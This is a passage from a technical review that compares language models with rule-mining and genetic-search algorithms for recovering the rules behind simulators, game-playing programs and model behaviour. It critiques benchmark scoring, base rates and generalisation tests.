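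One numeric function returns 9.7 for low inputs and 0.7 for high ones, with a steep drop around 5.7. GPT-4 ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but then wrote that the drop occurs between inputs of −6 and 0. Its code is wrong by about 9 at inputs such as 1 and 2. The code is right almost everywhere else, so the error score works out at about 0.04, well within the limit of 0.1. A rule based on this description would therefore pass even though its threshold was in the wrong place.

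Schwettmann and colleagues also hid exceptions in 15 per cent of the numeric functions by replacing the normal values over an interval of inputs with almost constant noise. They warned the agent in the prompt that there might be such an interval and asked for its bounds. Most of these intervals should be easy to find, because about fifty evenly spaced inputs would hit even the shortest, which were 5 units long. GPT-4 still missed some of the small ones.

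The score for code can also miss exceptions in a function's behaviour. If a function returns x, except between 40 and 60, where it returns 0, code that returns x everywhere has an error score of about 0.04 and passes. The test for descriptions has a better safeguard because it includes questions about the exception. For a function that returns "undefined" for South American countries and the capital for all others, two of the ten questions are about South American countries. A description that leaves out the exception can still get the other eight right, so it helps to report the two kinds of question separately.

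An exception in PySIRTEM would be much harder to find. Even if each of the thirty weekly testing rates had only three possible levels, there would be about 200 trillion schedules, too many to cover with a grid. Finding a rare exception would probably require a search for counterexamples.

### Recovering game-playing programs

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and harder test. Language models had to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play games, 15 for each of five games. The researchers chose the strongest players from programs that other language models had written for a tournament. The chosen programs have between 29 and 443 lines of code. They steer a snake around a board in BattleSnake, decide how to bet in Poker, and control territory in Halite, a tank in RoboCode and a team of robots in RobotRumble.

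The reconstruction took five rounds. In each round, the language model saw the hidden program play against 20 opponents and had up to 30 steps to improve its own version. It could also write up to five opponents of its own as probes. This is more restricted than running PySIRTEM on a chosen schedule, because the language model could put the hidden program in a particular position only by writing an opponent whose play would lead to it.

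The researchers scored each reconstruction by its action distance, which ranges from 0 for the same action to 1 for a completely different one. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. In RobotRumble, moving a robot in the wrong direction counts as 0.5, and moving it when it should attack counts as 1. They compared poker bets on a logarithmic scale. For a player with 1,000 chips, raising by 90 instead of 100 has a distance of about 0.015 and folding has a distance of 1, whereas a measure that accepted only exact matches would score both mistakes the same.

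The final score is

1 − D_min / D₀,

where D₀ is the average distance of a simple starter program and D_min is the lowest average distance that the language model reached in any round. If the starter has a distance of 0.60 and the best reconstruction 0.15, the language model has closed 75 per cent of the distance.

The test games were new, but the opponents came from the same pool as before, so the inputs were new but of the same kind. The hidden program played all the moves, and the evaluation compared each one with the move the reconstruction would have made in that position. The reconstruction therefore never had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. GPT-5's reconstructions in BattleSnake chose the wrong move about 15 per cent of the time. If those errors were independent, a reconstruction would match ten moves in a row only about 20 per cent of the time. If it played a game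 itself, it would soon reach positions that the hidden program would have avoided.

Twelve models using the same simple tools closed between 33.8 per cent (GPT-oss-120b) and 71.9 per cent (GPT-5) of the distance. GPT-5.5 closed 83 per cent with OpenAI's Codex tools and high reasoning effort. Newer models have come out since, so 83 per cent is probably not the limit. Complete or nearly complete matches were rare in the main comparison. GPT-5.5, at low effort with the simple tools, closed at least 99 per cent of the distance for 7 of the 75 programs, more than any other model.

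These scores slightly overstate performance because they use the best round rather than the last, and someone without access to the test scores wouldn't know which version to keep. Depending on the model, the final version was worse than an earlier one for 16 to 55 per cent of the hidden programs.

### Does it help to experiment?

Rahmani and colleagues compared four methods on four of the models. In active probing, the language model saw games and could also write opponents. In passive observation, it only saw games. With prose summaries, it saw no games, only reports by GPT-5.4-mini on how the hidden program seemed to choose actions, based on cases where the current reconstruction had chosen differently. In Bayesian selection, it wrote five separate programs after a single round of games, and a formula picked the one that fitted best, with a slight preference for short programs. The table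 gives the average action distance, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active probing | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Passive observation | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Prose summaries | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.20 (without Poker) | 0.34 (without Poker) |
| Bayesian selection | 0.23 | 0.28 | no valid code | no valid code |

Probing clearly helped only DeepSeek. The quality of the experiments seems to be part of the reason. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, to make the game last longer and expose the hidden program to more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Geng and colleagues found a larger benefit from active queries, but their language models could choose inputs directly.

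Prose summaries did better than the averages suggest. On Halite, they gave the best result for all four models, and GPT-5's distance fell from 0.31 with probing to 0.20. DeepSeek's average of 0.20 with summaries leaves out Poker, its best game with probing. On the other four games, probing averaged about 0.25, so summaries did better. But in RoboCode, which depends on exact speeds and angles, GPT-5's distance doubled from 0.08 to 0.16 with summaries. A short prose description can apparently be a better starting point than raw data when the behaviour doesn't depend on precise numbers. This is mildly encouraging for rules like ruleXplain's, though the summaries were rewritten in every round to address the current mistakes.

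Bayesian selection came last for GPT-5, but the method used only one round of games and did not allow the programs to be corrected. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that repeated correction helps than that the Bayesian formula is weak.

Small differences in the table mean little, since most of the results come from one run per hidden program. When the researchers repeated the main experiment five times with Gemma 4 31B, the results for individual programs were fairly stable in Poker and BattleSnake but varied a lot in the other three games.

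As a baseline, the researchers drew five other programs at random from the same tournament for each hidden program and kept the one closest to it. The baseline's average distance over all five games was 0.35, worse than almost every result in the table. But in RoboCode its distance was 0.10, better than the reconstructions by GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemma, which had distances between 0.16 and 0.19 even with probing.

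As in ruleXplain's reconstruction test, an explanation could be useful without being correct in every part. Rahmani and colleagues had five language models write programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs. Their programs won more often when the models had the imperfect reconstructed code than when they had only the rules of the game, and more often still when they had the real code. The weaker models gained the most.

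### Written rules and working copies

A language model may reproduce a system's behaviour and still describe it badly. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored reproduction and description separately. Agents explored 25 web games, such as Sokoban and Connect Four, each at five levels of difficulty. They could click, press keys and look at screenshots, but they couldn't see the code. For each game, an agent then had to produce a working copy and a written list of the rules. Language models compared both with a reference list of the true rules and judged how closely the copy resembled the original on screen.

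| Model | Written rules | Rules in the copy's code | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Grok v4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 |
| Deepseek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Every model did best on appearance and worst on the written rules. Claude Opus 4.8 made copies that looked almost perfect, but its written rules earned only about half the available marks. Code scored higher than the written rules even though the judges gave half marks for partly correct written rules and not for partly correct code. The most likely explanation is that agents leave out rules they have implemented. An agent might program the edge of the board correctly but not mention that pieces can't leave it.

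The scores have two weaknesses as a measure of explanations. The judges assessed the copies' rules by reading the code rather than playing the games, so they may have missed bugs that only appear in play. The score for the written list counts how many of the true rules are on it but deducts nothing for false rules, which are the greater danger for ruleXplain. A list with every true rule and ten invented ones would get full marks.

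Qiao and colleagues could test each list more directly by having a different model build the game from the list alone. Any rule that the list omitted or misstated should then cause a difference in play, unless the second model happened to supply the correct rule. This problem mostly disappears if the rules are already code, as with the Python version of R1, because the explanation is itself the program that runs.

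### Taking the same program to a new place

GPT-4.1 had to adapt ruleXplain's rules to the new epidemic curves. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, ran a cleaner test of generalisation, in which the explanation stayed exactly as it was. Their system, ROTE, watches an agent move around a grid and predicts what it will do next. A language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, writes many short Python programs that might explain the agent's moves so far. ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits, using Bayes' rule:

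p(program | moves) ∝ p(moves | program) × p(program)

The last term can favour short programs. To calculate p(moves | program), ROTE assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the move the program predicts and divides ε equally among the others, which allows for occasional mistakes. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible moves, the actual move has a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't, so each correct prediction instead of a wrong one multiplies the program's weight by 45. After 20 moves, a program with 19 correct predictions has about 2,000 times the weight of one with 17. ROTE runs the programs with the highest weights and combines their predictions.

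In one experiment, the agents followed ten scripts the researchers had written, such as patrolling the grid or collecting blocks of one colour. ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps, then predicted its next ten moves on a different map, using the programs from the first map with the same weights. Its accuracy fell, but it still did better than the three alternatives: a neural network trained to imitate the agents, a language model that predicted each move directly, and a system that inferred the agents' goals and beliefs.

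Python ran the old programs unchanged, so no language model could adjust them to the new map. E1 lacks this control. Any success ROTE had on the new map came from the programs and their weights.

But Jha and colleagues scored only the predictions. They knew the ten scripts, so they could also have checked whether the programs with the most weight followed the same rules, but they didn't. A combination of several programs can predict well even if none of them is a good explanation.

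Keeping several candidate rulesets would also help with PySIRTEM. If three rulesets explain the baseline equally well, more runs on which they all agree won't separate them. The analyst can instead look for testing schedules on which their predictions differ and run the simulator on those, since a single such run can eliminate a ruleset.

### What would the commonest answer score?

As with R1, a high percentage of correct predictions means little without the base rate. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project by Tey and Jiang, has this problem. They looked for short Python programs that imitate the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old language model, and tested the programs on held-out data from two tasks.

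In the first task, Gemini received the price of a house, its floor area and its distance from a school, and recommended for or against buying it. The program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has a floor area of more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 distance units from the school. It rejects all other houses. The program matched 87 per cent of Gemini's answers.

Tey and Jiang conclude that Gemini applies a rule with these three thresholds, but they don't report how often it answered "no". If it did so for 85 of 100 houses, a program that always returned "no" would score 85 per cent, only two percentage points below the program with the three thresholds. On the measure by Mayne and colleagues, with "always no" as the baseline, the explanation would then achieve (0.87 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 13 per cent of the possible improvement. If Gemini's answers were evenly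 split, the same score of 87 per cent would represent 74 per cent of the possible improvement. The program returns "yes" only when a house meets all three conditions, so "no" may well have been much more common.

The condition about the school also looks odd, since most buyers would not object to a house for being too close to one. Asking Gemini about the same houses at several distances from a school would show whether it has this preference. If its answers don't change, the condition probably reflects a coincidence in the examples.

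In the second task, Gemini picked its favourite of two numbers. The program always returns the second number and was right in 72 per cent of cases. This is also the most common answer by position, so the program scores zero if the score measures improvement over always giving that answer. If the numbers were in random order, the program still identifies a real preference for the second position, because a model with no such preference would pick the second number about half the time. The program does not explain the other 28 per cent of choices. Gemini may prefer certain numbers enough to pick them in either position. Presenting every pair in both orders would separate that preference from the preference for position.

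### Matching the behaviour without finding the rule

Tey and Jiang also tried to recover 11 short programs that they had written or chosen themselves, so they could check the results. One of the programs converts marks into letter grades. Their models tended to find the right structure, a chain of "if" and "else", but put some thresholds in the wrong place, such as the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. If marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, this mistake affects only three of the 101 possible marks. If all marks are also equally likely, a program with no other errors would agree with the real one 97 per cent of the time, despite having the wrong minimum mark for an A.

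Testing every mark from 88 to 95 would reveal the cause, while more random test cases would only make the 97 per cent figure more precise. The equivalent for R1 is an intervention test with early testing rates close to 0.04, the threshold for Low. If initial growth only becomes rarer above 0.10, the rule has the wrong threshold, even if it did well on random schedules.

Some rival explanations will pass even this kind of test. Rahmani and colleagues point out that different programs can behave almost identically over as many games as a language model can feasibly observe. If two rulesets give the same prediction for every schedule that PySIRTEM accepts, no run of the simulator can distinguish them. Someone who only wants to predict infections can use either, and the shorter one is easier to use.

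## Comparing language models with rule-mining algorithms

Algorithms could learn temporal rules from data well before language models could write them. Biswas and colleagues did not compare ruleXplain with any of these algorithms, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.1 was the right choice. Most of these algorithms need both trajectories that a formula should accept and trajectories that it should reject, so they couldn't use ruleXplain's examples, which all have nearly the same output.

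### Learning a formula by genetic search

In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) start from trajectories labelled "good" or "bad" and look for a formula in signal temporal logic that is true of the good ones and false of the bad ones. An outer search chooses the structure of the formula and leaves its numbers blank, as in "x is always above _ from time _ to time _". An inner search fills in the blanks. The whole procedure runs as follows:

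1. Generate a set of starting formulas, some simple and some random.
2. Find the best numbers for each formula.
3. Keep the better half and make new formulas from it, usually by swapping random parts of two formulas and occasionally by changing one part, such as turning "above" into "below".
4. Find the best numbers for the new formulas, pool them with the old ones, keep the best and return to step 3.

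Trying every combination of numbers would take too long, so the inner search estimates the scores of untried combinations and next tries one whose estimate is high or very uncertain.

The score compares the robustness of the good and bad trajectories:

G = (mean for good − mean for bad) / (standard deviation for good + standard deviation for bad)

Suppose the good trajectories have a mean robustness of 5 and the bad ones a mean of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. G is then 4/2, or 2. If the standard deviations were 4, the classes would overlap heavily and G would be 0.5. In both cases the formula is true of a typical bad trajectory, so the algorithm finishes by shifting the thresholds. A shift of 3 changes the means to 2 and −2.

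Long formulas can simply encode the training data, so step 3 also subtracts a penalty for size. The published penalty is proportional to p^size, where p⁵ = 0.5, and the paper describes this as a 50 per cent penalty for formulas of size 5. But the same expression gives a penalty of only 25 per cent at size 10, which would favour long formulas. Nenzi and colleagues presumably meant 1 − p^size, which gives 50 per cent at size 5 and 75 per cent at size 10.

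One test used 2,000 artificial ship tracks, half of them normal. The algorithm classified every track in the validation data correctly and took 73 seconds. One of its formulas was

(x₂ > 22.46) until[49,287] (x₁ ≤ 31.65),

which means that the second coordinate stays above 22.46 until, at some time between 49 and 287, the first coordinate is 31.65 or less. One kind of abnormal ship drops below 22.46 too early, and the other never gets to 31.65. An older method based on decision trees was wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but its formula for the same data had nine temporal conditions and would be of little use to a coastguard.

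The second, harder test used 288 breaths from a patient on a ventilator. In half of them, the patient had tried to breathe in, but too weakly to trigger the machine. The genetic algorithm misclassified 17 per cent of the breaths and the decision trees 23 per cent. The formula that Nenzi and colleagues give as an example depends on the rate of change of the air flow. They had supplied this as a separate signal, which the algorithm could not have derived on its own.

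### Mining conditions on a model's inputs

Formulas learned from experts' labels describe the labels. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, get the labels from the model instead, and their method is probably the closest precedent for ruleXplain. The user states a requirement for the output, such as a car never going faster than 120 miles per hour. The algorithm then looks for an environment assumption, a formula about the inputs alone that guarantees the requirement. In ruleXplain's terms, the user supplies the consequent and the algorithm finds the antecedent:

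1. Run the model on random inputs, and label each input good or bad according to whether the output meets the requirement.
2. Go through formulas with blank numbers, from the shortest to the longest.
3. For each formula, try between 4 and 10 sets of numbers and calculate every input's robustness for each set. A standard decision-tree learner uses these values to separate good inputs from bad ones.
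4. If the tree is accurate enough, convert it into a formula. A branch such as "the robustness of 'x is always above 3' is more than 2" becomes "x is always above 5".
5. Search for an input that satisfies the formula but leads to an output that breaks the requirement. If the search finds one, add it to the bad inputs and continue. If not, return the formula.

The temporal formulas matter most when effects are delayed. In one of the paper's examples, the second signal copies the first after a delay of under 20 time units in one class and over 30 in the other. A decision tree using the raw value at each moment grew to 179 nodes and did no better than guessing. A single formula separates the classes: whenever the first signal reaches 0.1, the second does so within 20 time units.

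The method's main weakness appears in a model the researchers built themselves. Its output oscillates too strongly if a second input falls below zero within 3 seconds of the first. After 6,084 seconds, the algorithm returned the condition that the second input must stay at zero or above for 5 seconds. This formula classified all the training and test data correctly but is stricter than necessary. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the training data contained no cases between 3 and 5 seconds. A single run with a gap of 4 seconds would have exposed the error, but the search in step 5 only tries inputs that satisfy the formula, which wrongly excludes this one.

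For a car with an automatic transmission, the requirement was a speed of at most 120 and an engine speed of at most 4,500 revolutions per minute. In 28 seconds, the algorithm found a formula that requires the throttle to stay below 40.4 from time 240 to 480, and the formula was right for 98 per cent of the test inputs. It puts no limit on the throttle before time 240, so hard acceleration that ends by then is an obvious counterexample to try.

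For R2 in the PySIRTEM ruleset, the requirement would be a numerical version of "a peak forms between days 29 and 43". If every random testing schedule led to such a peak, there would be no bad inputs, and the analyst would learn in step 1 that R2 needs no antecedent. GPT-4.1's prompt doesn't allow a rule without an antecedent, because it requires a responsible input trend for every phase.

Different rule-mining algorithms can also find different formulas for the same data. Mohammadinejad and colleagues tried their learner on the ship tracks, and it produced a formula that describes normal ships using only one of the two coordinates. This formula classified 99 per cent of the test tracks correctly, but has almost nothing in common with the one from the genetic search.

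### SymbolBench

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *SymbolBench*, compared language models with specialised algorithms on systems whose true structure they knew. The benchmark has three tasks:

- Recover the differential equations behind a set of curves. There are 156 systems with one to four variables, from fields such as physics, epidemiology and cell biology.
- Recover a Boolean network, in which every variable is on or off and a logical rule determines its next state from the current states. There are 65 networks, mostly of genes.
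- Recover a causal graph showing which variables influence which others, and after what delay. There are 190 of these.

The language models were Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mathstral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and ChatTS-14B, a model built for time series. All date from 2024, and the four with published sizes were small even then, at 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each of up to 100 rounds, a model proposed several answers, a program scored them, and the best went into the next prompt.

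For the differential equations, the language model wrote only the form of each equation, with the letter c in place of every constant, and an optimiser fitted the constants. The table gives the percentage of the variation in the curves that the equations explained. "Outside" means the system started from conditions outside the range used for fitting. The prompts included the field and descriptions of the variables as context.

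| Method | One variable, within range | One variable, outside | Four variables, within range | Four variables, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR (genetic search) | 96.9 | 88.2 | 74.6 | 23.8 |
| ProGED (grammar of equations) | 95.5 | 74.1 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| ODEformer (neural network trained on equations) | 83.4 | 54.1 | 34.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0 | 61.8 | 93.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning step by step | 97.4 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 34.6 |
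| Mathstral-7B, reasoning step by step | 96.2 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.8 | 70.8 | 88.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 69.9 | 49.4 | 28.3 |
| ChatTS-14B | 95.1 | 63.8 | 78.7 | 25.0 |

With one variable, PySR is clearly the better choice because its equations are much more accurate outside the fitted range. With four variables, most of the language models fit the curves better than PySR does, but none of the methods works well outside the range. Testing Qwen only within the range, where it scores 93.3, would miss this problem.

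One of the paper's examples shows that equations can fit curves closely without describing the process that produced them. The curves came from an epidemic model with susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered groups. Qwen proposed a set of purely linear equations, with no term for contact between infected and susceptible people, and described them as something like ecological cycling. Their fit scored 0.9998 out of 1. Another proposal, which Qwen described as the same type of epidemic model that produced the curves, scored 0.34.

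On Boolean networks, the genetic algorithm LogicGep beat every language model. It reached an F1 above 0.8 on 96.9 per cent of the networks, and on 76.9 per cent when tested from new starting states. The best language model, Qwen with context, did so on 9.2 and 10.8 per cent, respectively. In one network, a language model's rule for a gene required another gene to be both on and off, so the rule could never be true.

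Liu and colleagues point out that a Boolean network has no constants to fit. In a differential equation, well-chosen constants can make up for a slightly wrong form, but a Boolean network has no such way to compensate for a wrong rule. ruleXplain's rules have no fitted constants either, so the Boolean result is the more worrying precedent for them. Much larger language models exist now and would probably do better on all three tasks, so LogicGep's lead may be smaller today.

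Neither the language models nor the specialised algorithms were clearly better on the causal graphs. The best language model, ChatTS, had an F1 of 54.4, compared with 52.7 for the best specialised algorithm, and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 37.

### Context and combined methods

Liu and colleagues conclude that context helps on all three tasks, but for Qwen the gains were mostly small. When the prompt already contained earlier attempts, adding context raised F1 on the causal graphs from 50.5 to 53.4. On four-variable equations outside the fitted range, it made almost no difference (19.1 without context, 19.4 with it).

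The earlier attempts seem to have mattered more, and they made the results worse, possibly because the loop keeps the equations that best fit the known curve and so encourages similar ones. Without earlier attempts or context, Qwen scored 29.2 outside the range. Reasoning step by step, with both in the prompt, raised the score to 34.6. Within the range, all four prompts scored between 91.0 and 93.6, so a user who checked only the fit could not have chosen between them.

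The researchers also combined GPT-4o-mini with genetic search, using it either as a proposer that wrote the starting formulas or as a judge that scored candidate formulas on plausibility as well as fit.

| Method | Equations, within range | Equations, outside | Boolean networks (F1), within | Boolean networks (F1), outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search alone | 27.6 | 14.9 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
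| GPT-4o-mini alone | 39.3 | 24.1 | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| Search with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 31.7 | 16.3 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Search with GPT-4o-mini as proposer | 89.5 | 69.3 | 77.5 | 67.9 |

The genetic search was LogicGep for the networks and GPLearn, a simple program, rather than PySR for the equations. The language model's proposals greatly improved the results on equations but made LogicGep's results considerably worse. A search seems to benefit from a language model's starting points only if they are better than its own. The judge made little difference on either task. Each combination used only one language model and one search program, so other pairs could give different results.

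### Recent methods that use no language model

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) learn a formula by asking a teacher to label sequences of events as acceptable or not. In their example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up the next one but can't write this in temporal logic. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the labels so far and adopts one of the smallest. It then picks another formula from the list, constructs a sequence that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and asks the teacher to label it. Either label eliminates one of the two formulas. If no such sequence exists, the formulas are equivalent and the learner drops the second one without asking the teacher.

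If the right formula is on the list and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, it always ends with the right formula or an equivalent one. In tests with 36 target formulas, it did so in all 180 runs. When it could query any sequence, it needed 16.2 labels on average, including ten for random sequences at the start. The list sometimes drew on more than five million formulas.

When the learner compared only three rival formulas per round, it often stopped at a wrong one. In simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service, 60 random tests caught only 3 of 135 such failures. The undetected formulas were wrong so rarely that random testing had almost no chance of catching them.

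A simulator could replace the teacher and label as many examples as needed, but someone would first have to turn its numbers into events, such as "testing is Low this week". The size of the rules is a bigger obstacle. Even without its time windows, R1 has eight symbols (three labels, three temporal operators, "and" and the arrow), and all six PySIRTEM rules joined together would have 53. In one run, raising the size limit from eight symbols to nine increased the number of formulas to 31 million. The method might be able to find one rule at a time, but not a whole ruleset.

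*Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces STELLE, a classifier built from temporal formulas. Its average accuracy on ten data sets was 0.64, while one of the black-box classifiers reached 0.79. Its explanations of single correct decisions were short, averaging 4 to 9 symbols on the three data sets examined. One example is that a signal reaches 2.156 at some point between times 30 and 40. Explanations of whole classes were much longer on two of the three data sets, averaging 30 and 102 symbols, so mined formulas are not always readable. STELLE is also a replacement for a black box, so explaining an existing classifier would require training STELLE on that classifier's decisions.

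Two other projects start from a trained neural network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, which extracts rules from programs that learned by trial and error to play Pac-Man or drive on a simulated motorway. LEGIBLE records what the program does in many situations, then uses RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, to find conditions that distinguish the situations in which the program chose a particular action. One rule is that Pac-Man avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.

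LEGIBLE then uses people's knowledge of the game, such as its symmetries. If a rule is good for going north, its mirror image should be good for going south. LEGIBLE forces the program to follow the mirrored rule, and if the score rises, the program had not learned to handle that situation. This is an unusually practical test of an explanation, but it only works where there is a score to improve.

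*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents an open-source tool for symbolic distillation, an approach it describes as still underexplored. Symbolic distillation means finding equations that reproduce what a neural network computes.

### Dividing the work

A mining algorithm is the better first choice for finding a single rule about a fast simulator with a handful of signals and a clear requirement for the output. It fits the thresholds to the data and, with a fixed random seed, returns the same formula every time, whereas the accuracy of GPT-5.1's rules for heartbeats varied from run to run. Mining can also run on a laptop, where it took between 13 seconds and an hour and 41 minutes for the three models that Mohammadinejad and colleagues studied. Some of the algorithms have guarantees, but these hold only if a formula of the permitted size exists.

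A language model is most useful for choosing which signals the formula should use. One trained on text about epidemics might suggest total testing over the past month, which a mining algorithm would consider only if somebody had put it on the list of candidates. A language model can also give signals sensible names and write rules in whatever format suits the reader, as ARGOS does with Python. These advantages grow with the number of variables, because the number of possible formulas grows so fast. But they depend on telling the language model what the variables mean, which ruleXplain deliberately avoids.

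The two can share the work in much the same way as in SymbolBench's equations. For R1, the language model could write this template:

"If testing of people with symptoms stays below c₁ for the first three weeks, and testing of people without symptoms rises by at least c₂ a week, then infections grow by at least 10 per cent in some week between days 15 and 29."

An optimiser would then use a few thousand runs of PySIRTEM to choose c₁ and c₂. The optimiser should maximise the difference in how often growth follows between runs that meet the conditions and runs that do not, with a minimum number of runs in each group.

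Fitting the numbers first also makes failures easier to interpret. If R1 does badly with a threshold of 0.04, either the threshold or the template could be wrong. But if growth follows in 90 per cent of all runs, and in no more than 92 per cent of the runs that meet R1's conditions for any choice of c₁ and c₂, the template is the problem. The language model should then propose a different template instead of adjusting the numbers. The search for counterexamples and the final test on new runs would follow as before.

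The language model's suggestions should affect which formulas the search tries first, but should not exclude any. Roy and Huang tested this with deliberately wrong hints. The learner still found the right formula in all 180 runs when it used the hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, but in only 117 when it used the same kind of hint to exclude formulas. They simulated the hints instead of using a language model, but a language model will certainly give some wrong ones.

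A mining algorithm with a plain list of templates should therefore run on the same simulations as the language model. If the language model's templates do no better than the plain list on new runs, there is little reason to keep using the language model, except perhaps to put the finished rules into words.
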